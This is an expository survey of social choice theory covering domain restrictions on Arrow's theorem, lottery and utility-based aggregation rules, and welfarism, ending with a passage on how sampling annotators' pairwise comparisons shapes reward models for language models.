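Le Breton and Weymark show that the last step fails when people have different admissible orderings. Suppose person 1 must rank d first, person 2 must rank it last, and both can order a, b and c freely. Society can order a, b and c as person 1 does and rank d last. Person 1 then dictates on every nontrivial pair, but society follows person 2 on every pair that contains d.

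### Bundles of public goods

Suppose a town is choosing how many hectares of park and kilometres of road to provide. Residents may have any preferences that satisfy three standard assumptions:

- **Continuity.** A small enough change to either bundle does not overturn a strict preference.
- **Strict monotonicity.** More of one good and no less of the other is always better.
- **Convexity.** A mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two.

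A pair of bundles is trivial when one has at least as much of both goods as the other, since everyone then prefers the larger bundle. Residents can disagree about any other pair.

An example is the triple a = (1, 6), b = (2, 3) and c = (5, 1), where the first number is hectares of park and the second is kilometres of road. A resident who would always trade one hectare for one kilometre ranks the options by their totals, 7, 5 and 6, and so puts b last. A resident who wants parks and roads in a ratio of about 2 to 3, and has little use for a surplus of either, puts b first. Every other ordering is possible too, so the triple is free. This is because b lies below the straight line from a to c.

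If b is instead (4, 5), which lies above that line, nobody can rank it last. By convexity, the midpoint of a and c, (3, 3.5), is at least as good as the worse of the two, and (4, 5) has more of both goods than the midpoint. Single-peaked preferences also prevent the middle alternative from being ranked last, but they do so in every triple, whereas here free triples surround the restricted ones.

Those free triples also form chains. Take any two nontrivial pairs {x, y} and {u, v} whose bundles contain some of each good. Let w be a bundle with no parks and a lot of road, and z one with no roads and a lot of park. If those amounts are large enough, {x, y, w}, {x, w, z}, {w, z, v} and {z, v, u} are all free triples. Each shares two bundles with the next, so the same person dictates on both pairs. A further step covers bundles with none of one good. The domain is therefore saturating, and Arrow's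 result still holds even though every resident has the preferences that economics textbooks assume.

A stronger restriction escapes Arrow's theorem when there are only two goods. Suppose each resident would trade parks for roads at a fixed personal rate, however much of each the town has. Society can then adopt the preferences of the resident with the median rate, choosing consistently between the two middle residents when the number of residents is even. Le Breton and Weymark confirm that this rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence and has no dictator. With three goods, each resident has two independent rates, so there is no natural median, and the domain is saturating.

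Preferences based on distance from an ideal budget behave the same way. They are single-peaked when spending has one dimension, but Kim Border proved in 1984 that Arrow's conditions are inconsistent when it has two or more. So replacing majority rule with another rule based on pairwise comparisons would not solve the problem in the earlier town budget example.

### Private goods and selfish preferences

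With private goods, an alternative specifies a bundle for each person. Selfish people do not share a list of admissible orderings, so step 4 of the local method fails. Under the same three assumptions about preferences for one's own bundle, the method still shows that one person dictates on every nontrivial pair. But a pair is now nontrivial only if each person could rank it either way. If one person gets the same bundle in both alternatives, or more of everything in one of them, the result does not apply to that pair.

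In 1983, Border used this gap to construct a functional with no dictator. For two people, it divides the alternatives into four classes and ranks every alternative in a higher class above every alternative in a lower one.

| Class, from best to worst | Whose preferences order the class |
|---|---|
| Both people get something | Person 2 |
| Only person 1 gets something | Person 1 |
| Only person 2 gets something | Person 2 |
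| Nobody gets anything | One alternative, so no order needed |

Person 2 is not a dictator, because society would rather leave person 2 with nothing than leave person 1 with nothing. Weak Pareto holds because every strict social ranking agrees with at least one person's preferences. But person 2 alone determines the social ranking whenever both people get something, however little, so this is not a satisfactory way to divide goods fairly.

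The rule also works only because a bundle can be empty. Suppose society compares giving Ann 2 loaves and 2 bottles with giving her 1 of each. Ann must prefer the first, so the pair is trivial for her. But she could rank 4 loaves and half a bottle anywhere relative to those two bundles, including between them. If Ann dictates on nontrivial pairs, we can construct a third alternative that gives her this bundle and gives the others bundles that they too could rank either way. Society then follows Ann when it compares the third alternative with each of the original two, so by transitivity and independence it also follows her on the original pair. No third bundle works when the worse alternative leaves Ann with nothing, because she must prefer anything to nothing.

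If everyone must receive at least a little of something, Arrow's conditions again imply dictatorship. Georges Bordes and Michel Le Breton generalised the argument in 1989 with a condition called hypersaturation. According to Barberà and colleagues, later work extended the approach to economies where limited resources rule out some combinations of bundles.

### Redekop's theorem

These results assume the domain contains every preference of a certain type, but real populations may be less varied. In 1991, James Redekop asked how much variety a domain must lose before it can escape Arrow's theorem.

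His measure of variety uses questionnaires, which are finite lists of answers of the form "I strictly prefer bundle x to bundle y". The continuous, monotone preferences consistent with a questionnaire form a basic open set, where monotone means only that more of every good is better. A domain of individual preferences is somewhere dense if, for at least one consistent questionnaire, it comes arbitrarily close to every preference in the corresponding set, meaning that however many further consistent answers we specify, some preference in the domain gives them all. Otherwise it is nowhere dense, and in this sense topologically small.

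Redekop proved that if there are at least two public goods and everyone has the same set of admissible preferences, an Arrow-consistent domain must be nowhere dense. The proof, as Le Breton and Weymark describe it, starts with bundles close to a single bundle. Answers to a finite questionnaire reveal almost nothing about how someone ranks very similar bundles, so people can rank nearby bundles in any strict order, as long as no bundle has at least as much of every good as another. The local method therefore gives a dictator in a small neighbourhood of each bundle, and overlapping neighbourhoods must have the same dictator. To compare two distant bundles, the proof follows a path along which the dictator's satisfaction rises steadily, and society agrees with the dictator at each small step.

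This makes it hard to use survey data to justify an escape from Arrow's theorem. Suppose every resident gives the same strict answers to a thousand questions, and we admit every continuous, monotone preference consistent with those answers. The domain is still an open set, so Arrow's conditions remain inconsistent on it.

A topologically small domain can still be plausible, however. Economists routinely assume convex preferences, even though the set of convex preferences in the town example is nowhere dense among all continuous, monotone ones. That set is also still Arrow-inconsistent, so smallness is necessary for escaping Arrow's theorem but not sufficient. Redekop later proved similar theorems that measure size within narrower families, including convex preferences and, with at least three goods, preferences with fixed exchange rates. These theorems are harder to dismiss because the comparison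 is with preferences that economists already consider reasonable.

Le Breton and Weymark conclude that some version of Arrow's theorem typically holds on economic domains unless the alternatives lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked. The exception may be slightly broader, since preferences in the two-good case with fixed exchange rates are single-crossing. Once people can differ in two independent ways, free triples tend to overlap. The other escapes, which involve the empty bundle or place d first or last, rely on a break in the chain, and the rules described above let one person control most of what lies on one side of the break.

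### Lotteries and intransitive preferences

Another way to add structure is to let the outcomes be all lotteries over a finite set of alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives and people compare lotteries by expected utility, as economists usually assume, the domain is saturating. Any three lotteries that do not lie on a line form a free triple, and these triples are easy to link.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, obtain a positive result by no longer requiring preferences to be transitive, either for individuals or for society. The usual reason for requiring transitivity is to guarantee a best option, but Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that continuity and convexity are enough for this when the available outcomes form a closed, bounded and convex set. Write p ≻ q for a strict preference and p ~ q for indifference. Every individual preference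 and the social preference must satisfy:

- **Continuity.** For every lottery p, the lotteries strictly better than p form an open set, as do those strictly worse.
- **Convexity.** Both sets are convex, and each remains convex when we add the lotteries indifferent to p.
- **Symmetry.** For all p, q and r and every λ between 0 and 1, if q ~ ½p + ½r and λp + (1 − λ)r ~ ½p + ½q, then λr + (1 − λ)p ~ ½r + ½q.

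These three conditions hold exactly when some function φ represents the preference, with φ(b, a) = −φ(a, b) for all alternatives a and b, such that

p ≻ q if and only if Σ p(a) q(b) φ(a, b) > 0,

where p(a) is the probability of a under p and the sum runs over all pairs of alternatives. The number φ(a, b) shows how much a counts against b in comparisons of lotteries. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(a, b) is the difference between two utilities.

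Each person may hold any preference in the same admissible set, whatever preferences the others hold. This set must contain complete indifference, the reverse of each preference in it, and every preference obtained from one in the set by renaming the alternatives. For any admissible preference and any four or fewer alternatives, there must be another admissible preference that ranks those alternatives the same way and places them all above some other alternative.

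The aggregation rule must satisfy anonymity and strong Pareto, and if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. Independence applies to sets of available alternatives, so if two profiles agree on all lotteries over a, b and c, the social preferences over those lotteries must agree. Brandl and Brandt note that even their own rule would violate a version of independence that applied to every convex set of lotteries.

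With at least four alternatives, these conditions force φ(a, b) to be 1, 0 or −1 for everyone. A person then prefers p to q exactly when they are more likely to prefer a draw from p to an independent draw from q than the reverse. With at least five alternatives, the only possible rule adds up everyone's φ. Society then prefers p to q if a randomly chosen person is more likely to prefer the draw from p to the draw from q than the reverse. When p and q are single alternatives, this is majority rule.

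In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates choose between four budgets. The delegates form four groups of 25, 20, 45 and 10 members, with the orderings ABCD, BACD, CADB and DBCA respectively. Majorities prefer A to B by 70 to 30, B to C by 55 to 45, and C to A by 55 to 45. The best outcome for society is a mixture of one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, which no other mixture beats. The method that selects the best mixture, or lottery, is called maximal lotteries.

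One serious drawback is that the result is not a social welfare functional in the usual sense, because the social preference need not be an ordering. The majority cycle among A, B and C remains, and the rule only adds a compromise that none of the three defeats. Individual preferences can also be cyclic. For example, someone with the ordering abcd prefers c for certain to a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of a and a 60 per cent chance of d, prefers that lottery to one with a 60 per cent chance of b and a 40 per cent chance of d, and prefers this second lottery to c for certain.

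Under the rule, strength of preference also makes no difference. Anyone with the ordering abc must prefer a 51 per cent chance of a and a 49 per cent chance of c to getting b for certain, even if b is almost as good as a and c is a disaster. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people's choices fit this pattern, including its cycles, but that does not make the pattern reasonable when one outcome is a disaster. The restriction also suits budgets poorly, because it excludes diminishing returns to spending on a department.

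Expected utility and independence are compatible with anonymity only if each person sorts the alternatives into at most two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable. Society then ranks alternatives by how many people find them acceptable, which is approval voting. The result is still a social ordering, but no one can rank one acceptable alternative above another.

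## Functionals on profiles of utilities

Arrow's theorem still holds under most domain restrictions that economists find natural. Sen's functional instead takes a utility profile U = (U₁, …, Uₙ) as its input, with one numerical function for each individual. Uᵢ(x) is individual i's number for alternative x, and the utility vector U(x) lists everyone's numbers for x. The functional is still a map F : D → 𝓡, but D is now a set of utility profiles.

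Independence is weaker here because it requires society to rank x and y the same way in two profiles only if each alternative has the same utility vector in both. Adding up utilities satisfies this condition because the sums for x and y don't depend on any third alternative. It also satisfies weak Pareto and anonymity, always produces an ordering, and has no dictator. Sen's framework therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility result, provided the utilities can be meaningfully added.

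Arrow's framework is the special case in which only each person's ranking of the alternatives matters. Suppose the social ordering never changes when we replace each Uᵢ with φᵢ(Uᵢ), where φᵢ is any increasing function and can differ from person to person. Then any two utility profiles that represent the same preference profile lead to the same social ordering, so F is in effect a functional on preference profiles, and Sen's form of independence becomes Arrow's.

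### What the numbers allow us to compare

An invariance condition requires the social ordering to stay the same when the utility scales change in specified ways. The more changes it permits, the less information the utilities carry. In the table, a and aᵢ are any constants, b and bᵢ are positive constants, and φ and φᵢ are increasing functions.

| What we can compare between people | Permitted change | A statement that survives it |
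|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinal utility) | Uᵢ becomes φᵢ(Uᵢ) | Ann prefers x to y |
| Nothing (cardinal utility) | Uᵢ becomes aᵢ + bᵢUᵢ | Ann gains twice as much from y to x as from z to y |
| Levels | Uᵢ becomes φ(Uᵢ) | Ann is better off at x than Bob is at y |
| Differences | Uᵢ becomes aᵢ + bUᵢ | Ann gains more from y to x than Bob loses |
| Levels and differences | Uᵢ becomes a + bUᵢ | Both of the previous two |

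For example, suppose Ann's utility is 5 at x and 2 at y, while Bob's is 1 at x and 3 at y. The sum is higher at x, by 6 to 5. If we multiply Bob's utilities by ten, he still prefers y to x, but the sum is now higher at y, by 32 to 15. The next table adds two other changes and a second rule, maximin, which ranks alternatives by the utility of the worst-off person. Each pair of numbers gives Ann's utility and then Bob's.

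| Change | x | y | Larger sum | Larger minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | (2, 3) | x | y |
| Multiply Bob's utility by 10 | (5, 10) | (2, 30) | y | x |
| Add 10 to Bob's utility | (5, 11) | (2, 13) | x | x |
| Take logarithms of both | (1.61, 0) | (0.69, 1.10) | y | y |

Adding 10 to Bob's utility changes who is worst off but not how much anyone gains or loses, so it reverses maximin's ranking but not the sum's. Taking logarithms preserves the order of all four numbers but not the distances between them, so it reverses the sum's ranking and leaves maximin's unchanged. The sum therefore requires utility differences to be comparable between people, while maximin requires levels to be comparable. Rescaling one person's utility alone can change the ranking under either rule.

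The product of utilities does give the same ranking after that change if all utilities are positive. It is higher for y than for x, by 6 to 5 in the original profile and by 60 to 50 after we multiply Bob's numbers by ten. But if we add 10 to Bob's utilities, it is higher for x, by 55 to 26, so the product requires a meaningful zero for each person. John Nash proposed a rule of this kind for bargaining in 1950, with zero as each person's utility if negotiations fail. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that a fixed zero is itself information that we can compare between people.

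### Why cardinal utility alone does not avoid a dictator

Preferences over lotteries can give each person a cardinal scale. If Ann is indifferent between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c, then under expected utility theory her utility for b is halfway between her utilities for a and c. We then know the relative sizes of her utility differences, but not how they compare with Bob's. Sen proved that this additional information is not enough to rule out a dictator. If there are at least three alternatives, any functional on a universal domain, which contains every utility profile, has a dictator if it satisfies weak Pareto, independence and cardinal invariance without comparability.

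The proof uses the fact that a straight line can pass through any two points. Suppose Ann's utilities for a and b are 5 and 2 in one profile, and 100 and 1 in another. The change of scale −65 + 33U₁ turns 5 into 100 and 2 into 1, even though her preference seems much stronger in the second profile. Since she prefers a to b in both profiles, the line slopes upwards, so the change is permitted. The same method works for every other person who ranks a and b the same way in both profiles.

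By invariance, applying these changes to every alternative in the first profile leaves the social ordering the same. The resulting profile agrees with the second one on a and b, so by independence society ranks the pair the same way in the second profile as in the first. The social ranking of a and b therefore depends only on how individuals rank them, and Arrow's theorem applies.

A cardinal scale adds information to an ordinal ranking only when there are at least three alternatives. If Ann's utility for c is one-third of the way from her utility for b to her utility for a, every permitted change of scale preserves that proportion. But under independence, the social ranking of a and b cannot depend on it, because it involves c. Cardinal utility therefore avoids the theorem only if we also compare utilities between people or weaken independence.

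### One ordering for every profile

Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent between two alternatives whenever each person assigns them the same utility. On a universal domain with at least three alternatives, this condition and independence imply that society judges every profile by a single ordering R* of utility vectors:

x R y at profile U if and only if U(x) R* U(y).

This is the welfarism theorem, which Sen derived in 1977 by strengthening a result that d'Aspremont and Gevers published the same year. The theorem assumes nothing about fairness, or even that more utility is better. It lets us study one ordering of lists of numbers, which is much simpler than studying a table with a row for every profile.

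The proof shows that the names of the alternatives do not matter. Suppose that a has the vector u and b has the vector v at some profile, and that society ranks a at least as high as b there. Consider another profile where a and c both have u, and b still has v.

1. By independence, society still ranks a at least as high as b.
2. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent between a and c.
3. By transitivity, society ranks c at least as high as b.
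4. By independence, it does so at every profile where c has u and b has v.

We have replaced a with c, and can replace b in the same way. Repeated replacements reach every pair, including the pair (b, a), as they did in the proof of Arrow's theorem. So if society ranks an alternative with vector u at least as high as one with vector v in one case, it does so in every case.

We must still show that R* is an ordering. To check transitivity for three vectors u, v and w, we need a profile at which three alternatives have those vectors. The social ordering at that profile is transitive, so R* is too.

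Pareto indifference without independence does not guarantee that a single ordering of utility vectors determines the social ranking. The Borda count, with tied alternatives sharing points equally, satisfies Pareto indifference but violates independence. Suppose x has the utility vector (1, 2) and y has (2, 1). If a third alternative has (0.5, 1.5), the Borda count ranks x above y by 3 points to 2. If it has (1.5, 0.5) instead, y ranks above x by the same score. No single ordering of utility vectors can produce both rankings.

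### How much variety the domain needs

The proof relies on a rich domain twice. First, D must contain the intermediate profiles in which two alternatives have the same vector. Second, for any vectors u, v and w, D must contain a profile in which some three alternatives have those vectors, a requirement called attainability.

Attainability is much weaker than a universal domain and can hold even if people's rankings never vary. Suppose each of three people can receive 0, 1 or 2 units of a good, whatever the others receive, and everyone always prefers more for themselves. There are then 27 alternatives and one preference profile. Let D contain every utility profile that represents it. Given any three vectors, each person has at most three different numbers. We can assign these in increasing order to 0, 1 and 2 units, then find the alternatives that give everyone the right amounts. This is the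 utility version of the variety that the single-profile impossibility theorems require.

d'Aspremont and Gevers use attainability together with strong neutrality, which directly requires society to treat pairs with the same utility vectors alike. On a domain that satisfies attainability, strong neutrality is equivalent to the existence of R*, but Pareto indifference and independence may not imply it. Attainability therefore does not replace the first half of the proof.

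Bordes and colleagues show that the conditions of the welfarism theorem are enough on many economic domains. They adapt the local method, which extended Arrow's theorem through overlapping free triples, to triples on which every combination of utilities is possible. Within each such triple, the welfarism theorem holds and gives an ordering R* of utility vectors. Two triples that share a pair must have the same ordering, because the shared pair can take any two vectors, so R* carries over from triple to triple.

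Trivial pairs, which somebody can rank in only one way, again need separate treatment. In the earlier example, Ann must prefer 2 loaves and 2 bottles to 1 of each, but she might consider 4 loaves and half a bottle exactly as good as the larger bundle. If we can find such a substitute for everyone, Pareto indifference lets us replace the better alternative with one that R* already covers. This works for selfish people with ordinary tastes when there are at least two private goods and nobody's bundle is empty, whether or not there are also public goods. If there are only public goods and everyone has the same set of admissible utility functions, weak Pareto determines the ranking of the remaining pairs.

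It fails when one alternative is an empty bundle. Suppose the alternatives are bundles of public goods and everyone prefers more to less. Society could rank all nonempty bundles by one ordering of utility vectors and still rank the empty bundle above them, violating weak Pareto. The method does not apply to dividing a single good, because no triple is free when everyone simply wants more.

In a related theorem from 1980, Kevin Roberts showed that weak Pareto can replace Pareto indifference if we add a continuity condition, which Peter Hammond later corrected. There is then a continuous ordering of utility vectors such that society ranks one alternative strictly above another whenever the ordering ranks its utility vector strictly higher. If the ordering ranks two vectors equally, society may use information other than utilities to rank the alternatives. Bordes and colleagues extend this theorem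 to economic domains as well.

### Utilitarianism and leximin

Utilitarianism ranks alternatives by the sum of utilities. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, first compares the worst-off person at each alternative, whoever that is. If they are equally well off, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on.

For three or more people, four axioms on utility vectors bring out how the two rules differ:

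- **Strong Pareto.** This is the earlier condition applied to utilities, so (5, 1, 4) ranks above (5, 1, 3).
- **Anonymity.** Rearranging the numbers in a vector makes no difference, so (5, 1, 3) is exactly as good as (1, 3, 5).
- **Separability.** If some people are unaffected by a choice, their utility levels do not affect the ranking.
- **Minimal equity.** In at least one conflict between two people, society accepts a change that helps the worse-off person at the other's expense, without reversing their positions.

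If we also require that only differences in utility be comparable between people, the only possible rule is utilitarianism; if only levels are comparable, it is leximin. If both are comparable, the rule must either be leximin or rank the alternative with the larger sum of utilities higher whenever the sums differ. Requiring continuity then rules out leximin, because a tiny change in the worst-off person's utility can reverse leximin's ranking of two alternatives, however much everyone else stands to gain or lose.

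The sum follows from even fewer axioms. John Milnor's short argument, which d'Aspremont and Gevers apply to social choice, needs only weak Pareto, anonymity and the invariance condition for differences. Take two vectors with the same sum, such as (6, 1, 2) and (3, 3, 3). Anonymity lets us sort each vector from lowest to highest, and invariance lets us subtract the same amount from one person's utility in both. We subtract the smaller of the two numbers in each position:

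| Step | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | (1, 2, 6) | (3, 3, 3) |
| Subtract (1, 2, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Subtract (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The vectors are now identical, so society must be indifferent between the original two. If one vector has a larger sum, we can lower everyone's utility in it by the same amount until the sums are equal. By weak Pareto, society prefers the original to the lowered version, and therefore to the other vector.

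Hammond characterizes leximin without an invariance condition, using strong Pareto, anonymity and an equity axiom. The equity axiom covers any change that helps the worse-off of two people and hurts the better-off one, without reversing their positions or affecting anyone else. Such a change must not be ranked as socially worse, however small the gain or large the loss. This axiom makes the moral commitment easier to see than a condition on utility scales does.

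Suppose there are four policies, with these utilities for three people:

| Policy | Ann | Bob | Carl | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 40 | 40 | 82 |
| b | 27 | 27 | 27 | 81 |
| c | 3 | 10 | 12 | 25 |
| d | 3 | 10 | 10 | 23 |

Utilitarianism returns abcd and leximin returns bcda. Leximin puts a last because Ann would have 2 instead of 3, although Bob and Carl would each have 40 instead of about 10. Utilitarianism puts a above b because total utility is one unit higher in a, although Ann would have only 2.

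A compromise is to give the lowest utility the greatest weight, whoever has it. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the lowest, middle and highest utilities, the totals are 126 for a, 162 for b, 41 for c and 39 for d, so the ordering is bacd. This rule belongs to the generalised Gini family, which d'Aspremont and Gevers consider the least demanding way to avoid the main objections to both utilitarianism and leximin. It requires comparisons of both utility levels and utility differences, and somebody has to choose the weights.

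### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities from preferences over lotteries, without assuming an invariance condition. Suppose society and every individual rank lotteries by expected utility, and society satisfies Pareto indifference. Suppose also that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Then the social ordering ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

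By Pareto indifference, society's utility depends only on the individual utilities. When we mix two lotteries, each person's utility for the mixture is the corresponding average of their utilities for the two lotteries, and the same holds for society. A function that preserves these averages is a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights can be zero or negative unless we assume strong Pareto.

As Sen objected, the weights can change from profile to profile, so the theorem does not establish utilitarianism as a rule. Even at a single profile, it does not determine how much each person should count. If we double Ann's utilities and halve her weight, the social ordering stays the same.

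Peter Diamond questioned in 1967 whether society should rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose one of two identical twins can receive a unit of utility. We could give it to the first twin outright or toss a coin for it. The expected sum is 1 in both cases, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. In a later extension of the example, another coin toss gives either both twins a unit or neither of them anything. This option also guarantees that the twins end up equal. The expected sum is again 1, so a utilitarian has to be indifferent between all three options.

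### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism chooses the scales by a fixed procedure. It sets each person's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1, and then adds up the results:

Kᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − min Uᵢ) / (max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ),

where the minimum and maximum are taken over all alternatives in X. Changing a person's utility to aᵢ + bᵢUᵢ does not affect Kᵢ, so the rule needs only cardinal utilities and no prior comparison between people. It avoids Sen's impossibility result by violating independence.

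Arrow objected that adding an alternative everyone considers worst could change the ranking at the top. The following example starts with the first three alternatives, and d is added later.

| Alternative | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Rescaled sum without d | Rescaled sum with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 17 | 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 |
| b | 9 | 20 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 |
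| c | 8 | 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |
| d | 0 | 0 | – | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Adding d shrinks Ann's preference for a over b from 0.5 to 0.1 of her range, and Bob's opposite preference from 0.3 to 0.15 of his. So b overtakes a, although nobody wants d or has changed their mind.

d'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection is weaker if preferences are fixed and X already includes the worst imaginable outcome for each person, even one that could never happen. No further alternative can then lower anyone's minimum. The same reasoning requires X to include the best imaginable outcomes too.

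For example, suppose three people divide a cake, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. Person 1 can receive 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent, and the other two split the rest equally. The ordinary sum of utilities is highest when person 1 gets 30 per cent, the most equal division. If these are the only alternatives, relative utilitarianism chooses 5 per cent, because the others' shares vary only from 35 to 50 per cent and the rule rescales their small range of utilities to match person 1's. If X also includes the three divisions in which one person gets the whole cake, everyone has the same range of utilities, and the rule agrees with the ordinary sum. A wide set of alternatives therefore makes the rule less arbitrary, but only if we accept that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart in utility.

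Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, defend violating independence. They first quote an argument that if comparisons between people must be based on their preferences, we can only learn whose preference is stronger by looking at other alternatives. They then show that relative utilitarianism is the only rule for lotteries that satisfies a version of Arrow's axioms weakened chiefly to let society respond to intensity of preference.

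Amrita Dhillon's own version, from 1998, keeps a limited form of independence. Society may ignore an alternative if some lottery over the others gives each person the same utility as that alternative does. Arrow's example does not violate this condition, because no lottery over a, b and c is as bad for Ann and Bob as d. Schlag (2023) also weakens independence by specifying a context that determines which other alternatives and preferences matter.

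Karni and Weymark add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's conditions. The axiom applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. It fixes the weights Harsanyi left open, but the result depends on what counts as equal strength. Relative utilitarianism measures strength as a share of each person's utility range, so someone who cares little about any of the alternatives has as much influence as someone whose life depends on them.

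### Who may compare people's utilities

The other rules require utilities that are comparable between people. Arrow denied in 1950 that such comparisons were possible, but he later considered judgments of what he called extended sympathy, such as "it is better to be myself in state x than to be you in state y". These judgments compare utility levels, so they could support leximin, but different observers might disagree about them.

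Harsanyi expected observers to agree once they set aside their personal characteristics, since he thought that all people share a fundamental preference beneath their differences. Hammond instead interpreted the utility numbers as showing how much an ethical observer values different people's situations, not as measuring anything in those people's minds. Sen accepted that other people's behaviour can offer indirect evidence for interpersonal comparisons, but acknowledged that there was no commonly agreed way to make them.

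Observers who agree on all the facts can still assign people different utilities. Suppose a tax takes 19 from Ann's income of 100 and adds 12 to Bob's income of 4, with the other 7 lost in administration. A utilitarian who measures utility by income rejects the tax, because the total falls from 104 to 97. One who measures it by the square root of income approves, because the total rises from 12 to 13. The choice of scale determines how much income inequality matters, and d'Aspremont and Gevers call the selection of a profile the most difficult task in the approach.

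One response is to accept only the social rankings on which all reasonable observers agree, which may leave many pairs unranked. Another is to combine the observers' social orderings into one, but this again requires aggregating orderings, so Arrow's theorem can apply here too.

Sen also came to reject welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on people's utilities. Suppose Ann uses a wheelchair and has become so used to staying at home that her utility is the same whether or not the town builds ramps. If everyone else is indifferent too, Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent about the ramps. Sen argued in 1979 that justice should be concerned with capabilities, the things people are able to do and be, because people can, through no fault of their own, achieve different things with the same resources. John Rawls had earlier proposed comparing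 people's shares of primary goods, such as basic liberties, partly because he held people responsible for their tastes.

d'Aspremont and Gevers again allow an ethical observer to replace people's preferences with another assessment of how well off they are. Uᵢ(x) could then be an index of Ann's capabilities, which the ramps would raise. This answers Sen's example but weakens the case for the Pareto conditions, which draw much of their appeal from respect for what people want. An index may rank x above y for every person when everyone prefers y. d'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that the observer should perhaps defer to people's preferences in such a case, but then the index would no longer determine the social ordering by itself.

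## What samples and comparisons reveal about a population's profile

The functionals described so far take a complete profile as input, but in practice nobody has one for a large population and a long list of alternatives. The preference data used to train language models, AI systems that write text, fall far short of a complete profile. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores every response, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

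Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this procedure has to generalise from the responses people compared to all other responses, from the prompts in the data to all other prompts, and from the annotators to everyone else.

| Social choice | Learning from comparisons | What the data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Everyone whose values should count | A sample of annotators |
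| Alternatives | All possible responses to a prompt | The two to four responses on the screen |
| Preference profile | Everyone's ranking of all responses | A few comparisons from each annotator |
| Domain | The combinations of values that people might hold | Nothing directly, so the developer has to assume it |
| Social ordering | The ranking of responses by learned score | The scores themselves |

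A training procedure maps data, not profiles, to scores. The same profile can produce different data, depending on who answers and what they see, so the learned ordering is partly random. Two different profiles can also produce the same data, in which case the procedure has to treat them alike.

The choice of alternatives is less obvious than the table suggests, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) considers several. People could in principle rank whole settings of a model's parameters, but nobody could understand what they were ranking. They could also rank probability distributions over responses, which makes sense for a controversial question where always giving the same answer would be unfair. Most developers ask about individual responses because people find those easiest to judge.

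### Who belongs in the profile

A profile has one ordering for each individual, so somebody has to decide who the individuals are. Conitzer and colleagues start from the stakeholders, the people an AI system will affect. Some, such as small children, cannot easily state their preferences and may need someone to speak for them. If there are too many stakeholders to ask, a developer can draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint representatives.

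Developers have mostly hired annotators through crowd-work platforms and contractors instead. According to an analysis by Chalkidis, cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

Where annotators come from can decide which response wins. Suppose 60 per cent of people in the north prefer response x to response y, but only 30 per cent in the south do. If northerners are 80 per cent of the annotators, x wins 54 per cent of the comparisons. But if northerners are only 30 per cent of users, just 39 per cent of users prefer x. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but leave it centred on 54 per cent. A developer who knows both proportions can correct this by giving each southern answer more weight, provided that the annotators from each region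 are typical of it.

These weights give annotators unequal influence so that users count equally. Conitzer and colleagues mention a different use of weights, which is to give experienced evaluators more influence. This violates anonymity in the population as well as in the sample. They leave open whether democratic norms about voting should apply to AI development.

Even when everyone counts equally, the data may represent some people more accurately than others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who can afford human answers for only some comparisons and uses an AI system to predict the rest. It defines a person's supervision utility as 1 minus the average squared error of the training labels for that person. Human answers are treated as having no error. The developer chooses which answers to buy to maximise a weighted total of these utilities.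 One parameter gives a designated group more weight, and another, ρ, gives priority to people whom the data currently represent badly.

For example, Ann and Bob each have ten comparisons, and the developer can buy two answers. The predictions for Ann all have an error of 0.2, so her utility is 0.8. Two of the predictions for Bob have an error of 0.5 and the others are perfect, so his utility is 0.9. An answer from Ann raises her utility by 0.02, while an answer to one of Bob's two badly predicted comparisons raises his by 0.05. A developer who maximises average utility therefore buys both answers from Bob, although the data already represent him better. Doubling Ann's weight doesn't change this alone, and neither does the strong priority for badly represented people that Ding and colleagues use in their experiments (ρ = −5). If the developer doubles Ann's weight and also uses this priority,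 it buys both answers from Ann.

Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average utility can leave a group badly represented even when the budget could have met every group's needs, and that suitable weights can correct this. In their experiments, buying 20 per cent of the labels closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in predictive accuracy between training on AI predictions alone and training on true labels alone. But the preferences in the training experiments were synthetic, so this is evidence about how to allocate a budget, not about how well the method represents real people. Somebody also has to choose the weights, which affect whose preferences the data describe accurately. How much each person's preferences should count once we know them is a separate question.

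### How many answers are enough

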